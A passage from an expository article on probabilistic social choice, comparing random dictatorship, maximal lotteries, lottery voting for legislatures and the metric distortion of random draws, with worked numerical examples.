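where k is at least 0 and less than 1. With k = 1/2, giving Ann the good outright is worth 0.5 to the group, a toss with odds of 1/3 to 2/3 is worth about 0.72, and a fair toss is worth 0.75. If k were 1, W would be the square of u₁ + u₂, and the group would rank lotteries as a utilitarian does. Unlike random dictatorship, this group also accepts good compromises. An option worth 0.8 to both Ann and Bob is worth 1.92 to the group, far more than the toss.

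Epstein and Segal deal with the second toss by having the group judge every later step as part of the original lottery. If Ann wins and the planner tosses again, Ann's overall chance is 1/4 and Bob's is 3/4, which the group values at only 0.69. After the first toss, the group in effect gives less weight to the person who would have done better under the other result. Bob would have won on tails, so he has less of a claim after heads.

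An example in their paper shows how demanding this can be. Two people need one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and there are two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and both together are worth 3. The group chooses the plan with the highest product of the two people's expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser 2, a product of 24. If the group started afresh at that point, it would give the loser all the money, because that would raise the product to 10 × 3 = 30. Epstein and Segal's rule requires it to keep to the original plan.

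Both people preferred that plan beforehand, since giving all the money to the loser would have lowered their expected utilities to 6.5. But keeping to it means refusing help to someone who has just lost their health, because they might have won. A group could reasonably accept the coin's result for the indivisible good and still want to do more for the loser.

The theorem also supports random dictatorship less than it may seem to. The function above can be extended to larger groups by adding k times each squared utility and twice the product of each pair. Suppose the group must choose between two options, and every member values their favourite at 1 and the other at 0. If a strict majority favours one option, even by three to two, the group chooses it for certain rather than tossing a coin, whatever k is.

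Other quadratic functions behave differently. If the group minimises the sum of (1 − uᵢ)² over its members, it gives the two options probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, as uniform random dictatorship does. But the two methods differ with three options. If six members' favourites divide 3, 2 and 1, and everyone values all other options at 0, minimising the sum gives probabilities of 3/5, 2/5 and 0, so the last member's favourite is never chosen.

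### The aim behind random dictatorship

For any number of options, random dictatorship maximises the sum of the logarithms of each member's chance of getting their favourite, with each logarithm weighted by that member's weight in the draw.

To see this, let s(x) be the total weight of the members who like x best. Under a lottery p, each of them has a chance of p(x), so the weighted sum is the sum of s(x) × log p(x) over all options with some support. Random dictatorship sets p(x) = s(x). The sum under any lottery p, minus the sum under random dictatorship, is therefore

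the sum of s(x) × log[p(x)/s(x)].

The natural logarithm of a positive number t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t is 1. So the difference is at most the sum of p(x) − s(x) over the options with support. The s(x) add up to one and the p(x) to at most one, so the difference can't be positive. It is zero only if p(x) = s(x) for every option with support. If p gives such an option no chance, the logarithm of p(x) is minus infinity, and so is the difference.

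With equal weights, the group maximises the product of everyone's chances of getting their favourite. In the five-member group where three people like a best and two like b best, choosing a with probability 3/5 and b with probability 2/5 gives a product of (3/5)³ × (2/5)², or about 0.0346. A fair coin gives 0.0313, and choosing a for certain gives 0. Raising one person's chance from 10 to 20 per cent counts as much as raising another's from 40 to 80, which is why even a large majority can't reduce a small minority's chance to zero.

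Like Diamond's preference, the aim violates independence for the group and raises the question of whether to toss again. After Ann wins, Bob's remaining chance is zero, so a planner who counts only the remaining chances will want a second toss. If she counts chances from the beginning, she won't, because tossing again whenever Ann wins would lower the product from 1/2 × 1/2 to 1/4 × 3/4. A group that adopts this aim therefore has to remember the first toss, as Machina's parent does.

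A more serious weakness is that the aim depends only on each person's favourite option. Choosing the compromise c for certain counts as the worst possible result, however much Ann and Bob like it, because it is nobody's favourite. A group can therefore pursue this aim consistently and still fail ex ante efficiency.

The aim also changes with the available options. When a, b and c are all available, Ann gives no weight to a chance of c. If a drops out, c becomes her favourite of the two that remain, and she cares only about the chance of c, even though her preferences haven't changed.

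A group with one fixed aim can choose almost as random dictatorship does on every menu. Suppose the group maximises the weighted sum of the logarithms of its members' expected utilities, and every member values each option a thousand times as much as the next one down. Ann then values a at 1, c at 0.001 and b at 0.000001. When only b and c are available, her expected utility is 0.001 × [p(c) + 0.001 × p(b)]. The factor outside the brackets only adds a constant to the logarithm, which doesn't affect the group's choice. The rest is almost exactly the logarithm of her chance of c. The group's lotteries are therefore almost the same as those of random dictatorship, whether or not a is available.

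A group could thus defend random dictatorship as a way to pursue one stable aim, but only by treating its members as if they cared almost exclusively about the best option available, and few people do. If Ann and Bob actually value c at 0.8 and the group uses those numbers, the product of their expected utilities is 0.64 for c and 0.25 for the coin toss, so a group with the same aim would choose c.

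## A Pareto principle for choice probabilities

A group that follows expected utility can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey avoid this problem by not giving the group a preference. In their 2024 paper (since revised), they judge a planner by how often she chooses each option from each menu. They require her choice probabilities to respect whatever the members' choice probabilities have in common, and prove that only random dictatorship does this.

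### Members whose tastes vary

The options in the model are a finite set of policies. A menu is a finite list of lotteries over these options and may include lotteries that give one option for certain. Each member follows *random expected utility*, which means they have a fixed probability distribution over utility functions. Whenever they face a menu, one function is drawn from this distribution, and they choose the lottery with the highest expected utility under that function. This is stochastic rationalizability with utility functions in place of rankings.

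In *Random expected utility* (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer showed that choice probabilities fit this model exactly when they meet four conditions. The first is regularity. The second is a version of independence, under which mixing every lottery on the menu with the same lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The third is that people never choose a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu, so someone who could have a or b for certain never picks a coin toss between them. The fourth is a technical continuity condition.

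The economist Jay Lu gives two reasons to treat choices as random. An observer may be looking at a population of people who differ in ways she can't see, or at one person whose preferences shift. Both fit the model here, so a "member" can be a person with changing moods or a group of people with fixed but different tastes. The model doesn't cover people who randomise on purpose. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) describes people who do so because the items on the menu complement one another, and whose choices must violate regularity.

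The model also assumes that ties between lotteries have probability zero. A person with one fixed utility function would be indifferent between the best lotteries on some menus, so Ann and Bob fit the model only if their tastes vary at least slightly.

### What the axiom requires

In its simplest form, the axiom requires the planner to choose A from a menu at least as often as B if every member does. It also covers more precise agreements. If every member is at least twice as likely to choose A as B, or chooses A no more than 70 per cent of the time, the same must be true of the planner.

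For the exact version, let pᵢ(x, M) be the probability that member i chooses lottery x from menu M. Attach any number v(x), positive or negative, to each lottery on the menu. If

the sum of v(x) × pᵢ(x, M) over all x in M is at least zero

for every member i, then the same sum with the planner's probabilities must also be at least zero. This must hold for every menu and every choice of numbers. To express "A at least as often as B", let v be 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for everything else. For "at least twice as often", change the −1 to −2. For "A no more than 70 per cent of the time", let v be −0.3 for A and 0.7 for everything else.

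Suppose a town can build a park, a library or a pool, and the two members are equally large districts, North and South. Their residents' favourites divide as follows:

| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| South | 10% | 60% | 30% |

In both districts, the library has twice as many supporters as the pool, so the planner must choose it twice as often. She must also choose the park between 10 and 70 per cent of the time. Any probabilities that meet these conditions are a weighted average of the two rows. For example, 40, 40 and 20 per cent is the average with equal weights, and 55, 30 and 15 per cent is the average with a weight of 3/4 on North.

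Probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would pass the simplest form of the axiom on this menu, because the districts agree on only one pairwise comparison, that the library beats the pool. They fail the full axiom because 30 is less than twice 20. *Aggregation of Random Expected Utility Preferences in a Large Society* shows that in a society with a continuum of individuals, the simplest form is enough to make society's random utility function a weighted average of the individuals'.

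### Why the planner must draw a member

The main theorem is that the planner satisfies the axiom if and only if there are fixed weights α₁, …, αₙ, none of them negative and adding up to one, such that on every menu

p(x, M) = α₁p₁(x, M) + … + αₙpₙ(x, M).

A planner can produce these probabilities by weighted random dictatorship, in which she draws member i with probability αᵢ and lets that member choose from the menu. If she weights the districts by population, this amounts to drawing a resident of the town uniformly at random. As in Pattanaik and Peleg's theorem, one member may have all the weight.

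*Social preference ordering in a probabilistic voting model* (1975) had already proposed this rule, which averages individuals' choice probabilities and then lets chance decide. The new contribution is a Pareto axiom that leads to the average.

One direction of the proof is easy, because an average of sums that are all at least zero is also at least zero. The other direction uses a separation argument. On a single menu, each member's choice probabilities form a point in space. The weighted averages of these points fill the region between them, which for North and South is the line segment joining their two points. If the planner's point lies outside this region, some line or plane separates it from all the members' points. That line or plane gives numbers v(x) for which every member's sum is at least zero and the planner's is negative. If the planner's probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per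 cent, for example, the numbers 0, 1 and −2 give a sum of zero for both districts and −0.1 for the planner.

So far, the weights could differ from one menu to another. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey rule this out by using large menus of lotteries to reveal people's tastes. With three options, the possible lotteries form a triangle. Suppose a menu consists of many lotteries spaced around a circle inside the triangle. A person's utility function points in some direction across the triangle, and they choose the lottery furthest in that direction. Their choice therefore reveals their utility function to within a narrow range.

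Suppose no single set of weights makes the planner's distribution over utility functions an average of the members'. Then, by a more general separation argument, we can divide the utility functions into finitely many ranges and score each range so that the planner's average score is higher than every member's. On a large enough menu, each range corresponds to certain choices, and the planner breaks the axiom there. One set of weights must therefore work for all menus.

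### A planner who never randomises

In the town, choosing the park for certain breaks the axiom because neither district chooses it more than 70 per cent of the time. Choosing the library or the pool for certain also breaks the axiom because the planner must choose one exactly twice as often as the other.

The same problem affects any planner with a single utility function. On some menus, she always chooses one lottery. Since every member's tastes vary, we can add similar lotteries to the menu until every member chooses that one less than, say, 1 per cent of the time, while the planner still always chooses it.

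This argument depends on each member's own choices being random. If members had fixed utility functions, a planner who always copied the same member, including how that member broke ties, would satisfy the axiom without using chance. The axiom would still stop her from choosing a compromise that no member chooses. But to get a lottery between Ann and Bob, we would also have to require that both have some weight.

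### Strength of feeling and the median

A planner who maximises total utility must decide how strongly people feel. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey give an example with two equally large populations and two options, a and b. In the first population, 90 per cent of people prefer a, and in the second, 70 per cent prefer b. If b is worth 0 to everyone, and a is worth 1 to those who prefer it and −1 to the rest, the average utility of a is 0.8 in the first population and −0.4 in the second, so the planner chooses a with probability 1.

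If we multiply the second population's utilities by three, its average becomes −1.2, and the planner chooses b for certain. But nobody's choices have changed, so she couldn't use any data about choices to determine which scale is right. Random dictatorship with equal weights chooses a with probability 0.6 in both cases.

If the planner has other evidence about how badly people need a or b, she may still have good reason to use it, but random dictatorship lets her do so only by adjusting the weights.

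The same issue arises when economists measure who gains from a change in prices. A person's *compensating variation* is the amount one would have to take from them after the change to leave them as well off as before. It is negative if the change harms them. Suppose it is $100 for one person and −$20 for each of two others. The average is $20, which suggests a benefit, but the median is −$20 because most people lose. The average treats a dollar as equally important to everyone, while the median depends on how many people gain or lose.

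Random dictatorship supports using the median compensating variation. Suppose the planner would take the same payment from everyone if prices changed. With equal weights, her probability of choosing the new prices is the share of people who still prefer them after paying. The payment that makes her equally likely to choose the old and new prices is therefore the median compensating variation. Using a different percentile is like requiring a different share of people to favor the change.

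The median works less well as a ranking of lotteries. Suppose there are two equally common types of people and two new price lists. The first list is worth $2 to one type and −$1 to the other, and the second list reverses these amounts. If nobody minds risk, a fair coin toss between the lists is worth 50 cents to each person, so everyone prefers it to the old prices. But the median value of each list is −$1 (taking the lower of the two middle values), so a planner who ranks lotteries consistently with these medians must prefer the old prices to the toss. Random dictatorship avoids this mistake because whoever is drawn chooses the toss.

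The paper applies these measures to Japan's limits on car exports to the United States, which it imposed at the Reagan government's request from 1981 to about 1992. The economists Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes had estimated an average loss of $317 for households that bought a car. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey found an average of $319 or $331, depending on how they defined likely buyers, but a median of zero to the nearest dollar. Most of the likely buyers therefore lost little or nothing. The median doesn't reflect how much the minority lost, however, so the average is the better guide to the total cost.

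### Is agreement about frequencies a reason to match them?

The ordinary Pareto principle is justified because, if everyone prefers A to B, choosing B makes everyone worse off than choosing A would. That justification doesn't carry over to frequencies. Suppose each of three people wants A on 70 per cent of days and B on the rest, independently of the others. The axiom requires the planner to choose A exactly 70 per cent of the time. The following table compares four methods by how often a given person gets what they want that day.

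| Method | How often A wins | How often a person gets what they want | Meets the axiom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 100% | 70% | No |
| Take a majority vote each day | 78.4% | 79% | No |
| Draw a person each day, who chooses | 70% | 72% | Yes |
| Choose A on a random 70% of days, without asking | 70% | 58% | Yes |

The axiom excludes the best method, majority voting, although it permits the worst. Majority voting treats the three people alike and satisfies each of them more often than the draw does, but it chooses A more often than the axiom allows. *Towards a Theory of Elections with Probabilistic Preferences* (Fishburn and Gehrlein, 1977) also compares simple majority with a proportional lottery, for voters who may be uncertain which of two candidates they prefer.

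The axiom treats the last two methods alike because it depends only on how often people choose each option. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey say that they ignore correlation between members' choices. If the three people's moods always coincided, they would all want the same option every day. A planner who chose A on a random 70 per cent of days would still satisfy the axiom, but on 42 per cent of days she would choose an option nobody wanted.

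Matching makes more sense for beliefs. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* studies linear pooling, which averages people's probabilities for events. If every expert thinks that rain is at least 70 per cent likely, a planner who relies on the experts has good reason to think so too. But how often someone chooses A is not their opinion about how often the group should choose it.

The axiom is easier to defend when the members are populations, as in the town. The 10 per cent of North's residents and 30 per cent of South's who want a pool are real people, and it seems fair to give them a chance. But this argument relies on fairness to residents rather than agreement between districts. Each resident wants their own favourite for certain, so none of them wants the library to be twice as likely as the pool, and the districts share that ratio only by coincidence.

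Economists have discounted other kinds of agreement. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) uses a restricted Pareto condition that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler introduced in 2004. They wanted to avoid "spurious unanimities", in which people favour the same choice because of conflicting beliefs and tastes.

Matching frequencies may not even be the best way to agree with the members. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey measure agreement by the probability that the planner and a member would independently pick the same option. In the town, this is the chance that a randomly drawn resident of a district gets their favourite. Random dictatorship with equal weights gives 38 per cent for North and 34 per cent for South. A fair coin toss between the park and the library does better in both districts, with 45 and 35 per cent.

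No such improvement is possible if, on every menu, some weighted average of the members' choice probabilities is the same for every option that any of them ever chooses. The paper suggests that this should hold when there are enough members and they disagree enough. It doesn't hold in the town, and the improvement leaves the people who want a pool with no chance of getting one. Someone who thinks they should keep their chance has a good reason to prefer random dictatorship, but that reason is fairness to minorities, which the axiom was not supposed to depend on.

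### A compromise that nobody chooses first

Suppose again that Ann and Bob each like the compromise c almost as much as their own favourite, and that their tastes vary slightly from day to day. When a, b and c are all available, both choose c with probability zero, so the axiom requires the planner to do the same. With equal weights, she tosses a fair coin between a and b, although both people would prefer c to the coin toss.

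Suppose the menu contains two items, c and a fair coin toss between a and b. Ann and Bob both choose c, so the planner must choose c for certain. She rejects the coin toss when it is an item on the menu, but produces the same lottery herself when the menu is a, b and c. The axiom permits this because it involves no comparison between the lottery she produces by randomising and what else she could have chosen.

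Diamond's example, in which Ann and Bob have equal claims to one indivisible good, raises a similar difficulty. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey write that their model does what Diamond argues for. This is true if the menu is "give it to Ann" and "give it to Bob", since a planner with equal weights chooses each half the time. But Diamond compared giving the good to Ann with tossing a coin for it. On that menu, Ann chooses to be given the good and Bob chooses the coin toss. The planner therefore gives the good to Ann half the time and tosses the coin half the time, so Ann gets it with probability 3/4.

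## Majority winners, similar options and maximal lotteries

Random dictatorship never selects a compromise that nobody ranks first, even if it would win a majority vote against any other option. Suppose 99 people choose among four options. A third rank a first, a third rank b first and a third rank d first, and all 99 rank c second. Then c beats each of the others by 66 votes to 33, which makes it the Condorcet winner, but uniform random dictatorship never selects it.

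Random dictatorship can also disappoint a majority that shares a favourite. In an example from *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022), three of five members rank a first, one ranks b first and one ranks c first, and the last two both rank a second. The rule selects a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each. The three would be better off if a were chosen for certain. The other two would each lose a 1/5 chance of their favourite but avoid a 1/5 chance of their worst option.

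The main alternative is the *maximal lottery*, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in detail in 1984. It always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one.

### A game between two parties

In a game between two parties, each proposes an option without knowing the other's, and the group's members vote between the two. The *majority margin* M(x, y) is the number of members who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A party that proposes x against y gains M(x, y) points, and the other party loses the same number.

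A party that proposes a Condorcet winner never loses. If the majority preferences form a cycle, a predictable party always loses, so it should randomise, as in rock, paper, scissors. The game treats both parties alike, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some lottery at least breaks even on average, whatever the other party proposes. A lottery p is maximal if it does this, which means that for every option y

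the sum of p(x) × M(x, y) over all options x is at least zero.

*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes a maximal lottery as a randomised version of a Condorcet winner. If c is an ordinary Condorcet winner, every other option has a negative margin against it, so any lottery that gives another option a chance scores below zero against c. The only maximal lottery therefore picks c with certainty, which in the case of the 99 people is the compromise.

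On Condorcet's circle, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by one vote. A lottery breaks even against a only if it gives c at least as much probability as b. It breaks even against b only if it gives a at least as much as c, and against c only if it gives b at least as much as a. Each option therefore gets one third, as under random dictatorship.

The two rules differ when the majority margins in the circle are unequal. In one of Brandt's examples, two members rank the options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. Option a beats b by one vote, b beats c by three, and c beats a by one. To break even against every option, the maximal lottery must give each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. It therefore assigns 3/5 to a and 1/5 each to b and c, while random dictatorship assigns 2/5 each to a and b and 1/5 to c. Option a gets the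 highest probability in the maximal lottery because c, the only option that beats it, loses to b by the largest margin.

Exactly one lottery is maximal whenever the number of members is odd and rankings contain no ties. Ann and Bob have exactly opposite rankings, so every vote is tied and every lottery is maximal.

A planner can find a maximal lottery from the pairwise votes alone, which she can't do for random dictatorship. But these votes don't show how strongly people feel. In Zeckhauser's 101 Club, the maximal lottery selects the musical with certainty, although 100 of the 101 members would prefer a coin toss between football and ballet.

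### Merging electorates and copying options

A planner might try to influence a result by splitting up the voters or adding near-copies of an option. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) studied conditions that guard against both.

*Population-consistency* requires that if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Random dictatorship satisfies this because the combined group's lottery is an average of the two groups' lotteries. For example, if a group of two and a group of four are each split evenly between a and b, so is the group of six, and all three groups get the same even lottery. Maximal lotteries satisfy it because the combined group's majority margins are the sums of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that no other lottery beats in either group is also unbeaten in the combined group.

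Some reasonable rules fail. Suppose a group selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws one of three options with equal probability. Two groups of five have these rankings:

| Number of members | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c | a, c, b |
| 2 | c, a, b | b, a, c |
| 1 | b, c, a | c, b, a |

Both groups have a majority cycle, so each gives every option a probability of one third. In the combined group, a beats both b and c by six votes to four and wins for certain.

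Clones are options that appear next to each other in everyone's ranking, like two versions of one plan. *Cloning-consistency* requires that adding or removing clones not change the probability of any other option. Suppose six people choose between a park and a library, and the library could have a flat or a pitched roof. Three want the park, and the other three rank the flat-roofed library first, the pitched-roofed one second and the park last. Random dictatorship gives the park a probability of 1/2 whether one or both library designs are available.

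*Composition-consistency* also requires clones to share their probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. Suppose two of the park's supporters prefer a pitched roof and the third prefers a flat one. If the group were choosing only between roofs, random dictatorship would give the flat one a probability of 4/6 and the pitched one 2/6. The library's probability of 1/2 should therefore split into 1/3 for the flat roof and 1/6 for the pitched one. But random dictatorship gives the flat roof the whole 1/2, because everyone who ranks a library first wants a flat roof. Maximal lotteries satisfy composition-consistency. In this example, a majority prefers the flat roof, so they give the pitched one zero probability with or without the park.

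This failure isn't obviously a fault. Composition-consistency lets a group choose the building first and the design later without changing the odds. Random dictatorship allows this only if the person drawn first makes both choices. The park's supporters should have a say in the library's design if everybody will use it, but there is less reason to consult them if only those who wanted a library will use it.

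### The theorem on maximal lotteries

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that only maximal lotteries satisfy both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Their theorem covers rules that may return several lotteries when there is a tie. They assume that such ties are rare, that results change continuously with vote shares, and that a single voter choosing between two options gets the one they prefer.

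With two options, population-consistency allows many rules, from simple majority voting to a draw in proportion to votes. Adding composition-consistency leaves only majority voting. With more than two options, the proof shows that any rule other than maximal lotteries would return both a certain win for a Condorcet winner and an equal draw among several options on a range of similar profiles. The assumption that ties are rare excludes this.

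A second version of the theorem replaces composition-consistency with cloning-consistency and requires a Condorcet winner to win. Random dictatorship is population-consistent and cloning-consistent, so it fails only the Condorcet requirement. Someone who accepts the other two conditions can therefore choose between random dictatorship and maximal lotteries by deciding whether a majority should always prevail over a minority. The theorem assumes that it should, so it can't be used to justify that view.

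H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that no rule without lotteries can both be population-consistent and always select the Condorcet winner.

The original theorem describes an electorate only by the share of voters who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves it for electorates with a definite number of voters, which is how most of the field states its results. The paper also weakens the continuity assumption. It assumes only that if a small group joins ever larger copies of the same electorate and the result is always the same single lottery, then that lottery is one the electorate could choose alone.

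The 2026 paper also shows that the theorem needs an unlimited number of possible options. If the number is capped at five or more, other rules satisfy both conditions and sometimes return lotteries that are not maximal. This matters little in practice because those lotteries must still be approximately maximal.

### Lies and extra options

Gibbard's theorem implies that members can sometimes gain by lying under maximal lotteries, since these lotteries are ex post efficient and differ from random dictatorship. In Group 1 above, a beats b by three votes, and the other two margins are one vote each. The maximal lottery gives c a probability of 3/5 and a and b 1/5 each. If a member who ranks the options a, b, c pretends to prefer b to a, all three margins become one vote, and each option gets 1/3. The liar's first and second choices both become more likely, so the liar's expected utility rises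 whatever their exact utilities. Maximal lotteries are therefore not even weakly strategy-proof.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig report that nobody can manipulate the rule when there is a Condorcet winner. This is true if people judge a new lottery by whether it is more likely to give them something better or something worse than the old result, but not for everyone who maximises expected utility. Suppose three people rank the options b, a, c; a, b, c; and c, a, b. Option a wins for certain. If the first person submits b, c, a instead, the rankings form Condorcet's circle and each option gets 1/3. This person gains from the lie if a is worth less to them than the average of b and c.

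A group could try to make lying harder by counting only which option wins each vote, not by how much. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, found that the versions based on margins are among the most manipulable but are also the only Pareto efficient ones. A group that switches to another version therefore gives up efficiency.

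Maximal lotteries also violate regularity. On Condorcet's circle, b has no chance against a alone, but adding c raises b's probability to one third. A chair who favours b therefore has a reason to put c on the menu.

No rule can both follow the majority on every menu of two and satisfy regularity. Each of the three options on the circle loses one pairwise vote, so each has probability zero on some menu of two. Regularity would then require all three to have probability zero on the full menu, which is impossible because one of them must be chosen.

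Maximal lotteries still satisfy a weaker kind of consistency. If an added option has no chance on the larger menu, the lottery chosen there is also one the group could have chosen without that option. Random dictatorship has this property too. This consistency rules out the trick that the chair could use under the proportional Borda rule, adding an option that everybody ranks last. Under maximal lotteries, an added option can affect the others only if it would be a serious contender itself.

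### A group preference that runs in circles

Maximal lotteries are not stochastically rationalizable, since they violate regularity, but they do maximise an unusual group preference. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) compare two lotteries by drawing an option from each and then drawing a member of the group. The group prefers the first lottery if the member is more likely to prefer the first lottery's option than the second's. A lottery is maximal if the group prefers no other lottery to it.

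To reach this preference, they kept the Pareto and independence conditions of Arrow's theorem, required equal treatment of members and gave up transitivity. The group may therefore prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. With at least five possible options and a wide enough range of individual preferences, theirs is the only group preference that meets these conditions.

It remains only if individuals compare lotteries in the same way. Someone who ranks the options a, b, c must prefer a lottery with 2/3 on a and 1/3 on c to b for certain, even if b is almost as good as a. With four options ranked a, b, c, d, a person's preferences can form a cycle. This person prefers c for certain to a lottery with 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d, prefers that lottery to one with 3/5 on b and 2/5 on d, and prefers the lottery on b and d to c. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people have such preferences, but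 anyone who maximises expected utility does not.

Their main illustration divides a national budget. Of 100 delegates, 25 rank four proposals A, B, C, D, 20 rank them B, A, C, D, 45 rank them C, A, D, B, and 10 rank them D, B, C, A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The maximal lottery gives A and B a weight of 1/6 each and C a weight of 2/3, while random dictatorship weights the proposals by their 25, 20, 45 and 10 supporters. The resulting budgets, in per cent, are similar:

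| | A | B | C | D | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 26 | 25 |
| Transport | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 26 | 26.7 |
| Health | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 28.5 | 30 |
| Military | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

This group preference doesn't support Diamond's view that a fair toss can be better than either of its results. If a majority prefers a to b, the group ranks a coin toss between them below a and above b. The group randomises on Condorcet's cycle only because each single option loses to another, while no option or lottery beats the equal lottery.

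Circular preferences also seem to leave a group open to exploitation. A group that holds a might pay a little to exchange it for c, then pay again for b and again to get a back. Brandl and Brandt reply that if every mixture is available from the start, the group will choose the equal lottery and have no reason to trade it. This reply works well for a budget, which stays mixed, but less well for a draw, which leaves the group with a single option that two of its three members want to exchange. The group then needs a reason to honour the draw, like the mother with one treat and two children.

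### How often each rule uses chance

The result of random dictatorship is certain only if everyone with a positive weight has the same favourite. A maximal lottery is certain to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 and concluded that majority cycles are probably not widespread. Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig simulated 15 voters whose preferences depended on their distance from the options in a political space. A Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three options and 59 per cent of the time with fifty. Even with thirty options, the maximal lottery gave an average of fewer than four any chance of being chosen.

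Maximal lotteries rely less on chance than random dictatorship does, so minorities get their way less often. If 60 of 100 coworkers always prefer one restaurant for lunch and 40 always prefer another, the maximal lottery sends everyone to the majority's choice every day. Random dictatorship would send them to the minority's choice on about 40% of days. Letting the minority win sometimes is easier to defend for a daily lunch than for a single important decision.

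### Drawing ballots for a legislature

Lottery voting fills each seat in a legislature by drawing one ballot. Amar's case for it starts from the complaint that ordinary elections can waste a minority's votes year after year. A group with 40 per cent of the vote in every district wins no seats under majority rule. A party with 26 per cent of the vote overall can control the legislature if its supporters form narrow majorities in just over half of the districts. Whoever draws the boundaries can therefore decide which groups win seats.

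Under lottery voting, district boundaries don't affect how many seats a party can expect, provided the districts have equal numbers of voters. A party with 5 per cent support in each of 100 districts has about a 90 per cent chance of winning between two and eight seats, and less than a 1 per cent chance of winning none. Over the years, parties hold each district's seat in turn, roughly in proportion to their votes. Amar thought this would give local majorities a reason to treat minorities well, since a majority could not count on keeping the seat.

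One objection is that the draw might pick an extremist. Amar accepted this for governors and other single officials, because one eccentric governor could paralyse a state, but he thought one eccentric among fifty legislators could do little harm. He also suggested excluding candidates with less than about 1 per cent of the vote, mainly to stop everyone voting for themselves in the hope of winning a seat.

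Lotteries may also make decisions unstable. Amar opposed using them for votes on bills, because the losers could submit the same bill again the next day and hope for a better draw. His legislature would decide bills by majority vote. He expected its decisions to change little from one election to the next, because the law of averages would keep the middle of the legislature in roughly the same place.

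That is too optimistic when the parties are close. If a party has 55 per cent of the vote in each of 100 districts, it fails to win a majority of the seats about 18 per cent of the time. With 60 per cent of the vote, this happens less than 3 per cent of the time. Lottery voting represents small parties reliably, but chance can decide who controls a closely divided legislature.

The objection from accountability is harder to answer. Zakaras argues in *Lot and Democratic Representation* that governing elites are at least minimally responsive to voters who can remove them, although a vote gives only crude control over thousands of decisions. Under lottery voting, a representative whom 80 per cent of voters want to remove still has a one in five chance of staying. MEDLab's guide *lottery voting* warns that voters may feel they have less effect on the result, and notes that no large democracy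 uses the method.

Amar replied that lottery voting would make representatives more attentive, because every extra vote would improve their chances. He imagined an incumbent with 60 per cent support who could try to win over another 30 per cent of voters. The attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of losing half the existing supporters. Under majority rule, the incumbent is sure to win without trying, so the attempt only adds risk. Under lottery voting, the attempt raises the chance of re-election from 60 to 84 per cent.

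This is a good answer to the charge that representatives would have no reason to please voters, but voters would still lose the power to dismiss someone for certain. Amar also conceded that a representative from a small party might neglect the people who elected them to attract a larger group before the next draw. The voters whom lottery voting is meant to help could then win a seat without getting a representative who reliably speaks for them.

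## What the lottery costs and how a compromise can replace it

A draw among favourites can select an option that is much worse for the group as a whole than another. Computer scientists measure this loss by treating people and options as points in a space, like homes and possible sites for a library. The farther an option is from a person, the worse it is for them, so people rank nearer options higher. The planner sees the rankings but not the distances. A rule's *distortion* is the expected total distance from people to the option it selects, divided by the total distance to the best option, in the worst case over all rankings and all distances that fit them.

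Anshelevich and Postl (2015) proved in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* that uniform random dictatorship has a distortion of 3 − 2/n in a group of n people. The total distance between the group's members and the chosen option is therefore, on average over the draw, always less than three times the total for the best option.

### Why the draw costs less than three times the best option

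Let o be the option with the lowest total cost, yᵢ the distance from person i to o, and Y the sum of these distances. Suppose the group draws person i, whose favourite is x. Since i likes x at least as much as o, the distance from i to x is at most yᵢ. By the triangle inequality, the distance from o to x is then at most 2yᵢ.

Now take any other person j. A trip from j to x by way of o is at most yⱼ + 2yᵢ long, so x costs j no more than that. It costs i at most yᵢ. Adding up over the whole group, the total cost of x is at most

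Y + 2(n − 1)yᵢ.

The lottery picks each person with probability 1/n, and the average of the yᵢ is Y/n. The expected total cost is therefore at most Y + 2(n − 1)Y/n = (3 − 2/n)Y.

A lopsided group can bring the lottery as close to this bound as we like. Suppose options a and b are two kilometres apart. Of 100 people, 99 live at a and one lives just past the midpoint, on b's side. The group's distances to a add up to about 1 kilometre, and their distances to b add up to about 199. The lottery picks b one time in a hundred, so the expected total distance is about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 199 = 2.98 kilometres.

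The ratio is high here mainly because the group's total distance to option a is so small. The draw adds an average of only 20 metres per person. If the hundredth person were a permanent dictator, however, the total distance would always be 199 times the minimum.

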